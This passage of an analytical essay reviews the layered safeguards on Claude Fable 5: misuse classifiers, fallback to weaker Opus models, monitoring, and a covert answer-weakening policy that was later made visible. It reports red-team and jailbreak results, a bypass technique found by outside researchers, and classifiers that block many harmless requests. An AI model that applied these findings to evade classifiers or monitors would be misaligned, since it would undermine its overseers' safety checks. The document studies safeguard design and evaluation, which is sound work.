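The effects on people are probably the hardest to see. A company that trusts its shutdown procedure may release a model it would otherwise have held back, or give an agent access to more systems. Either decision raises d, the number of dangerous demands, and could raise p as well. This might still be reasonable, because people often accept extra risk for a more useful service. But the company should not then count the full dp(1 − q) as a gain in safety.

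There is little evidence from AI deployments on how often any of this happens. Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies of technical debt, meaning shortcuts in design or maintenance that cause trouble later. They identify 31 types in AI systems and warn that many stay hidden and spread through tightly coupled parts. This supports Perrow's general argument, but the review classifies problems in AI systems as a whole and does not give a value of h for a safety layer.

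The clearest example of an AI safeguard getting in the way of safety is a small one. In July 2026, safeguards on commercial models blocked Hugging Face's investigation of the intrusion. This delayed the defenders, but nobody has shown that it made the damage worse, and the safeguards were working layers rather than standby ones. There are no published figures for how often a standby layer in an AI service has caused an accident, or for how much less careful people become once they have one.

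Operators could collect some of this evidence with fairly little effort. They could log every time a backup engages, including false trips and drills, and record what it interrupted and whether anything broke. They could also test whether reviewers have relaxed by planting 300 dangerous cases in their ordinary work before adding the backup and another 300 a few months later. The reviewers should miss about 3 of the second set if p is still 0.01, and about 15 if it has risen to 0.05.

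## A worked review of Claude Fable 5 and its fallback model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that divert some requests to a less capable model. Within two months the company had apologised for one of the safeguards, withdrawn and restored the model, and retrained its classifiers for hacking and biology. It has published many of its test results, so an outsider can apply most of the checks, but some of the most important numbers are available only to Anthropic.

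### What happens to a flagged request

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to approved organisations, with some safeguards lifted. On Fable 5, classifiers check every request, and a Claude Opus model answers most of those they flag. When this happens, the user sees a notice, and the conversation stays with the Opus model unless the user switches back.

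The hacking safeguard has two stages, a probe and a separate classifier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as modelled on the company's constitutional classifiers. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* adds that users can turn off the automatic switch, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation. The fallback model depends on the topic and has changed since the release.

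| Topic of the flagged request | June 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive hacking | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8, for most requests on the subject | Opus 5, mainly for work that could also serve a weapon |
| Building frontier AI models | A weakened answer without notice, then Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Copying the model's abilities | Opus 4.8 | No answer, if the request tries to extract the model's reasoning |

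### The share of requests affected

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. It estimated that one safeguard, on building frontier AI models, would affect 0.03% of traffic. Mowshowitz quotes the original wording in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, which adds that fewer than 0.1% of organisations would account for most of that traffic.

Some secondary reports confuse the two. WinBuzzer attaches the 0.03% to a safeguard against distillation, which means training a rival model on Claude's answers. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) changes it to 0.03% of developers. Readers could also confuse the 0.03% with the 0.05% of traffic that Cunningham and colleagues' classifiers refused, but that figure comes from an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5.

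A share of sessions is also different from a share of requests. If every session had ten requests and flags fell at random, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.5% of requests. With 100 requests per session, it would be about 0.05%. The share of answers from the fallback model is higher, nearly 3% in the ten-request case, because the conversation stays with that model after a flag. Anthropic has not given a figure per request.

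The average also hides large differences between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, collects results from independent testers. Fable 5 switched to its fallback model on about 8% of the tasks in one general index and about 35% in a test of long professional tasks, and it refused nearly all of one company's questions on biology and hacking. These tests contain far more science than ordinary use does. A virologist would trigger the classifiers constantly, though a novelist might never do so.

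"Fewer than 5% of sessions" is therefore the best available answer for June 2026. Later updates increased flags on programming and reduced them on biology, so this figure may no longer hold.

### From the release to the August update

On 9 June, Fable 5 kept answering requests about building frontier AI, such as designing the systems that train it, instead of switching models. Anthropic altered the prompt or adjusted the model to make the answers less useful. Users got no notice, although the 319-page system card disclosed the policy. Anthropic said it worried that Fable 5 could speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. Its terms already banned using Claude to build competing models, but they do little to stop people willing to break them.

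The reaction was angry. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who develops open models and called the policy "appalling", and Jeremy Howard, who objected that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Ready, who runs a small travel app with its own ranking model, had the more practical complaint that there was no way to know whether a bad answer from Claude came from confusion, a hard problem or a hidden restriction.

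On 11 June, Anthropic apologised and announced that it would make the safeguard visible. According to its explanation, reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and making it robust takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, which let it release the model quickly with very few false trips. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false trips with the visible safeguard while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Mowshowitz thought the company had legitimate reasons for the restriction but had made a serious mistake in hiding it.

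Anthropic received the US government's order to bar foreign nationals the next day, at 5:21 pm Eastern time. The order took effect immediately and covered even the company's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from everyone but left its other models running.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers described a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* argues that other public models had the same ability, and that recalling every company's models over such narrow findings would halt new releases. It accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process. Perez notes that the directive is unpublished and its legal basis unstated,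 so outsiders know very little about the government's side compared with Anthropic's detailed account.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during routine programming. It also says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and considered them extremely strong.

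Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology safeguards on 6 August. It had launched the model with nearly all biology blocked, because a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months and it thought misuse could be catastrophic. For the update, staff rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Questions about symptoms or lab results now usually reach Fable 5, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The effect on total fallbacks depends on how many concerned biology. If half did, the total would have fallen by a little over 40%.

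### What works all the time and what waits

The classifiers are an essential working layer, since Anthropic would not release a model of this class to the public until it had them. But they cover only a few subjects. In a test of harmful requests across 16 policy areas, without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Fable 5 responded harmlessly 96.9% of the time and Mythos 5 97.1%, a difference within the margin of error. For many kinds of harm outside the classifiers' subjects, the model's training probably provides nearly all the protection.

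The fallback model is idle only in its fallback role. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 serve their own users every day, so a fault in either would probably be noticed quickly. This is close to Amazon's advice to keep a fallback in regular use.

If Fable 5 answers a dangerous request that the classifiers missed, the remaining safeguards are monitoring and staff responses to its findings, such as suspending an account, retraining a classifier or withdrawing the model. These responses are the standby layers. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to investigate attacks. The June withdrawal is the clearest public case of a standby layer being used, but it followed a government order, so it gives little evidence of whether Anthropic's monitoring would have led to the same step.

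### What the layers have in common

Unlike the classifier, the fallback model does not need to recognise danger, because it is supposed to be too weak to give much dangerous help. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) puts this more strongly, reporting that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

The system card's results suggest that falling back to Opus 4.8 greatly reduces the danger for some tasks only. Mythos 5 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working attacks in 88.4% of trials, while Opus 4.8 did so in 8.8%. On a test of reproducing known software flaws from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, so the fallback makes little difference there. This matters less given Anthropic's aim of withholding abilities that only its strongest models have, because other public models can find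 such flaws too.

Opus 4.8 has its own safeguards, but they are looser than Fable 5's. In Anthropic's test on a set of short hacking tasks, an automated attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of them and Opus 4.8, with its usual safeguards, 57%. Anthropic describes many of these tasks as simple and useful to defenders as well. Even so, 57% is too high to count the second set of checks as a strong barrier behind the first.

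The probe reads Fable 5's internal activity, so an input that changes how Fable 5 represents a request could affect both the probe and the model's own refusal. The separate classifier offers some protection, but it examines only what the probe has escalated. Estimating β for these two layers requires knowing how often Fable 5 refuses the requests that the classifiers miss, and Anthropic has not published that figure.

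A newer monitoring method shares even more with the model it monitors. Since June, Anthropic has asked Fable 5 to assess the safety of each conversation just after it responds. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier considers potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The paper also reports that it has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not found, which is good evidence that it adds something. But a user who has misled Fable 5 about the purpose of a request may also have misled it as an assessor. The 78% figure also leaves out any harmful conversations that the stronger classifier missed.

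### The burden on ordinary users

Anthropic chose to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, an approach it calls a "safety margin". A request has to look clearly safe to get through, so an attacker who fools the classifier slightly may reach only harmless material. For hacking, the margin on Fable 5 was much larger than on any earlier release. Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy". Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that users reported harmless requests being blocked and some sessions stopping mid-task.

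A false trip usually does less harm here than a refusal would, because the user still gets an answer from a capable model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 with its fallback scored 93.2% on a set of graduate-level science questions run by the testing company Vals AI. When Vals AI counted each refusal as a failure, the score dropped to 55.6%. On Vals AI's overall index, which has fewer questions on restricted subjects, the score dropped only from 75.1% to 74.9%.

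Some drawbacks remain even when the fallback works well. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to make probing the classifiers expensive, so a biologist may pay for a request that Fable 5 didn't answer. The 30-day retention rule led the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, to withhold its private questions.

The public record does not show what share of the fallbacks were false trips, but most probably were, because harmful requests are rare. Those false trips may still be a reasonable trade for protection against biological weapons. They are harder to defend for the routine programming requests that the July classifier began to flag, because, according to Anthropic, the technique the classifier was built to block exposed only ordinary defensive work.

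### Seeing the switch and acting in time

Users of Anthropic's apps can now see each switch, but developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 have to look more carefully. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that once a conversation has moved to Opus 4.8, later answers carry no marker of the switch, and only the usage record reliably shows which model wrote them. Some professional testers had to search separate logs to find out which model they had measured.

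The hidden safeguard was much worse in this respect. Users could not report false trips they couldn't notice, so Anthropic's claim of very few false positives rested on its own measurements alone. When switches are visible, users complain about them, and the company uses the complaints to improve the classifiers. Visible switches also help attackers, who learn when a classifier has fired and, through the developer interface, often which kind. Anthropic accepted that disadvantage in June, and on balance it was right to, because a safeguard that customers can't distinguish from a product fault makes every answer less trustworthy.

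Switching to the fallback model is fast, but recognising a dangerous task can take a while, because a long hacking task can look like ordinary programming at first. In a test of building attacks on the software inside the Chrome browser, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99%), after an average of 27 turns. Fable 5 may do some of the work before they intervene. The 99% is optimistic, because nobody was trying to evade the classifiers.

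When a request gets past the classifiers, responsibility passes to Anthropic's staff, but how quickly this happens is unknown. The company has promised to watch its main reporting channels around the clock and to begin deploying fixes for the most severe bypasses as soon as it confirms them. The new classifier took about two and a half weeks to reach users, but that period included negotiations with the government while the model was offline.

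### How well the tests cover it

Ordinary traffic tests the switch to the fallback model many times a day, but not whether the classifiers can withstand a skilled attacker, so Anthropic paid people to attack them. A public competition drew about 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours of work. Two succeeded, each on one of the simpler tasks, and nobody found a universal bypass, one that works across most hacking tasks. However, that competition targeted Opus 4.8, which had nearly the same safeguards as Fable 5 but a different probe. A private competition on Fable 5 itself drew only 2,000 submissions, none of which succeeded.

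Participants also had less freedom than a real attacker because they could not fully automate their attempts or rewind a conversation after a block. The UK AI Security Institute had more success against the final safeguards. Its staff got answers to single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, but they could not reliably complete a long one. The institute warned that these interim results came from a short test and do not measure how Fable 5 compares with other models.

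Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to hold for several days against expert attackers. They roughly did against complete attacks, but not against single questions. The company never claimed that the safeguards were unbreakable, and its plan relies on detecting a successful attacker before the damage spreads. The published tests provide much less evidence about detection. Anthropic reports only that the August biology classifier "generally" still triggers on dangerous material, without giving a rate.

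### What now depends on the fallback

A developer has to request the fallback on every call to Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues warn that a retry button or a secondary agent may build its own request without this setting, so a flag produces a refusal. A flag also produces a refusal if Opus 4.8 is overloaded or the customer has used up its allowance for that model. When several agents work together, only the one that triggered the classifier changes model, so the agents can end up differing in ability without the operator having planned for it. These failures are the safer kind because they interrupt work but do not release a dangerous answer.

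When a classifier fires partway through an answer, the automatic fallback keeps the text already written and Opus 4.8 continues from it. This saves the user's work, but Opus 4.8 then builds on what Fable 5 wrote, including the passage that led to the flag. Starting fresh would make the two models more independent, but the answer would be disjointed.

Anthropic also has to keep suitable older models available. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* shows that Opus 5.5 is now capable enough in biology to need its own fallback to Opus 5, and that both models send some hacking requests to Opus 4.8. Three generations of Fable and two of Opus now rely on Opus 4.8 for these requests. An Opus 4.8 outage would affect all of them, and before retiring it Anthropic will have to find another model that is good enough to satisfy users and weak enough to be safe.

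By the break-even test, the known harm from the fallback is small, mostly interruptions and weaker answers. It had a larger effect on the decision to release Fable 5 at all. Anthropic says that broad classifiers let it offer the model sooner, which gave many people a better tool but also exposed a more dangerous model to attack. The safeguards therefore have to offset a risk they helped create, and only Anthropic could supply the figures to show how well they do.

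| Check | What only Anthropic could know | How it would affect the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | How often Fable 5 refuses requests that the classifiers miss | A low rate would mean the two layers tend to fail together |
| Burden | The share of fallbacks that harmless requests caused | A high rate on routine work would favour a narrower classifier |
| Handover | The time from a missed request to an effective response | A delay of days would leave little protection against a fast attack |
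| Testing | Attack results for Fable 5.1 and 5.2 | Each model has its own probe, so the June results may not carry over |
| Dependence | The spare capacity of Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 | A surge in flags could turn fallbacks into refusals |

The burden would be the easiest of these to measure. Anthropic already retains the traffic, and a review of 400 randomly chosen fallbacks would give the share of harmless ones to within about five percentage points.
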